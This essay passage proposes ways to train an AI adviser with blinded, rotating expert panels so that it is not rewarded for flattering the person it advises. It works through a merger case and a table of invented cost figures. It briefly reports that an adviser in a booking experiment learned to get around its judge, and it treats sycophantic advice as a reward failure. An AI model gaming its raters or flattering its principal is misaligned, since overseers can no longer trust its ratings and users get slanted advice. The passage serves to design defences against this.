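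Even that solution requires a value judgement, because panellists must decide that lost jobs deserve a sentence and that, say, the merger's effect on carbon emissions doesn't. A developer can limit how much the panel's values influence what the adviser recommends, but those values will still affect which subjects the adviser raises.

### Four ways to divide the work

The developer can divide the work between the principal and the panel in different ways. The table compares four arrangements, using invented figures for the experts' time. Training uses 1,000 pairs of replies, 20 from each of 50 cases, and five panellists judge each pair. Each panellist needs 12 minutes per pair, or 6 if they look only for serious faults. Panellists who read a case's documents spend two hours on them. Where both the principal and the panel rate the replies, one pair in ten needs investigating, which takes two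 experts an hour each.

| Arrangement | Failure it prevents | Failure it leaves | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panel replaces the principal | Reward for flattering the principal | Advice that serves the panel's aims or ignores private facts | 1,000 |
| The principal rates, and the panel can veto | Reward for replies with obvious, serious faults | Flattery too subtle to veto | 500 |
| The principal states facts and aims, and the panel judges reasoning and candour | Reward for flattery, and most steering | Advice based on a slanted or incomplete statement | 1,500 |
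| Both rate, and experts investigate large gaps | Flattery or missing facts that only one side notices | Errors that both sides share | 1,200 |

Replacing the principal with a panel as the rater is the simplest option, and it may work well where people's aims hardly differ, as when someone asks whether chest pain needs urgent care. In the merger case, people's aims differ more. A veto costs half as much, but it still rewards the adviser for the principal's approval, and in the booking experiment with simulated users, the adviser learned to get around the judge.

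When both the panel and the person advised rate the advice, a large gap between their ratings is useful information. The chief executive might have rated the advice highly because she enjoyed the praise, or the panel might have misjudged it because it didn't know about her lender. A rule requiring developers to investigate such gaps might have delayed the GPT-4o update, which users liked and some testers distrusted. The developer must still decide what to do with disputed pairs during the investigation. Leaving them out of training is cautious, but it removes the cases in which candour and approval conflict. Comparing ratings also won't reveal a bias that both sides share, such as when the chief executive and the panel both admire bold deals.

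Having the principal state facts and aims requires more resources than the other arrangements, but it best answers the objection from authority. A developer could reserve it for decisions as large as the merger.

### Applying this to the merger

The chief executive first writes a statement of the facts, including the lender's condition, and backs it with documents where possible. She also states her aims: the company must survive, and she will pay up to $5 million a year to keep the factory open. The panel and the adviser both get this statement.

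A clerk who doesn't rate the replies removes her name and the company's. The clerk also checks the panellists for conflicts of interest, since they can't declare shares in a company they can't identify. Software then draws five people from the pool, at most two of whom earn fees from mergers. All five receive the same flat fee.

The clerk must also hide which answer the person advised hopes for, which is awkward because she has already announced the merger. The panel needs to know the consequences of withdrawing, so the clerk could write that it "would mean paying $5 million in fees and losing some of investors' trust", but leave out her praise for the deal in the press. Some panellists may still recognise the merger from the news, and a head of government would be even harder to disguise.

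For this reason, the developer should test whether the blinding worked. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts rated four replies to a Reddit-style post in random order without knowing their source, and at the end marked the ones they believed an AI had written. That study concealed who gave the advice, but the developer needs to conceal who receives it, so after scoring, panellists could instead guess who the principal is and which answer that person wants. If those who guess correctly gave the praise higher scores than the others did, the blinding failed and affected the scores.

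Panellists should score alone before they discuss anything, so that there is a record of their doubts. Tobacman's *Comparison of appropriateness ratings for cataract surgery* covers one panel that met in person and another that worked by mail. The two panels agreed on about 68% of scenarios and directly contradicted each other on only 1%, but the panel that met rated fewer scenarios uncertain and more of them appropriate. Discussion may have resolved real doubts, or it may have pressured the doubters into agreeing.

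Panellists use the form to judge whether each reply is correct about the price, includes what someone with these aims would need to know, is as confident as the evidence allows, and makes a recommendation that follows from the facts and her aims. The form has no question about whether the panellist would sign.

A reply that praises her plan as bold gets the price wrong. A blunt "don't sign" gets the price right but leaves out the lender, so its recommendation doesn't follow from her wish to keep the company alive. A better reply tells her that the price is about 20% too high, that losing the loan would probably be worse, and that before signing she should ask whether the lender would accept another source of money. Even a panellist who dislikes mergers could rate that reply highly on all four questions.

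A new panel then takes over for the next case. Rotation does little by itself. Gujarat's old rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but the plant picked the replacement, and false reports were common. When software picks the replacement, rotation makes it harder for raters to build a relationship with a principal and reduces the influence of any one panel's tastes.

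Changing panels too often wastes time, though. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. With the figures above, changing the panel after every five pairs instead of every 20 would quadruple the time spent reading and raise the total from 1,500 hours to 3,000. The developer should therefore keep one panel for the whole merger and change it between cases.

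The chief executive still decides whether to sign. If the panel misread her aims, for instance by treating the factory as a minor preference, she can correct that, and the panellists would then score the last question again. She can't change their accuracy scores. She should put any correction in writing and give her reasons, as Indian officials do when they overrule an auditor. If she revises her aims several times until the panel prefers the praise, the developer can see that and leave the case out of training.
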